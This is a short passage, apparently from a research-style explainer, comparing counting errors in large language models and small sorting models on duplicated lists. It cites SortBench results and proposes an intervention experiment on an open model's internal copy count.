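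These studies show that large language models, like small sorters, can write the wrong number of copies. They do not show that the cause is the same, and the correctly sorted doubled lists in SortBench are evidence that at least the stronger models do not follow the plain successor rule. Both kinds of model may still share a weakness in comparing counts over long runs. To test this, researchers would need to give an open model the same paired lists as a small sorter and change the open model's internal count of the remaining copies while it writes. Nobody appears to have published that experiment.
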